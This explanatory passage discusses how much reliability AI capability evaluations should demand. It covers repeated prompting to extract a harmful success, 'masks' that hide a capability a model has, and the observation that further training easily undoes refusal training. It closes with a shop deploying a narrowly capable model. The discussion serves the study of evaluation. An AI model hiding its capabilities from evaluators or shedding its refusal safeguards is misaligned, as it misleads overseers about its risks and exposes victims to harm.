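How much reliability we should require also depends on what we want to know. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, success in a single situation may be enough to cause concern. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many prompts and throw away the failures. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one success 87% of the time. Repeated attempts help less if the person can't recognise a success.

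The success must be one that luck can't explain, such as a long program that works. If the program is harmful, it makes little difference to the victim whether the model worked it out or memorised it. Masks, which keep a model from showing a capability it has, offer limited reassurance too, because people may be able to remove them. Harding and Sharadin point out that further training easily undoes the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. A model's failure on some variants is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

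Wang and colleagues' threshold of one success in eight attempts may be enough for someone who can check all eight answers, but someone who will act on the first answer needs the model to succeed much more often.

Suppose a shop wants to use the model that solves the jam problem as a list but not as a story. If customers type their questions in ordinary sentences, the model's 97% score on lists is little help to them, whether it lacks the skill or is blocked from using it. The shop should test the model on the kinds of wording its customers use. An all-correct score would show how often the model answers a question correctly in every one of those wordings.

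But a narrow ability can be enough for a narrow job. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who has memorised which vases are forgeries and works for an auctioneer who sells only those vases. He can't detect forgeries in general, but he can do that job. Similarly, the shop could use its model if customers filled in a form that always produced a list. The model would become unreliable if the shop replaced the form with a box for typing questions.
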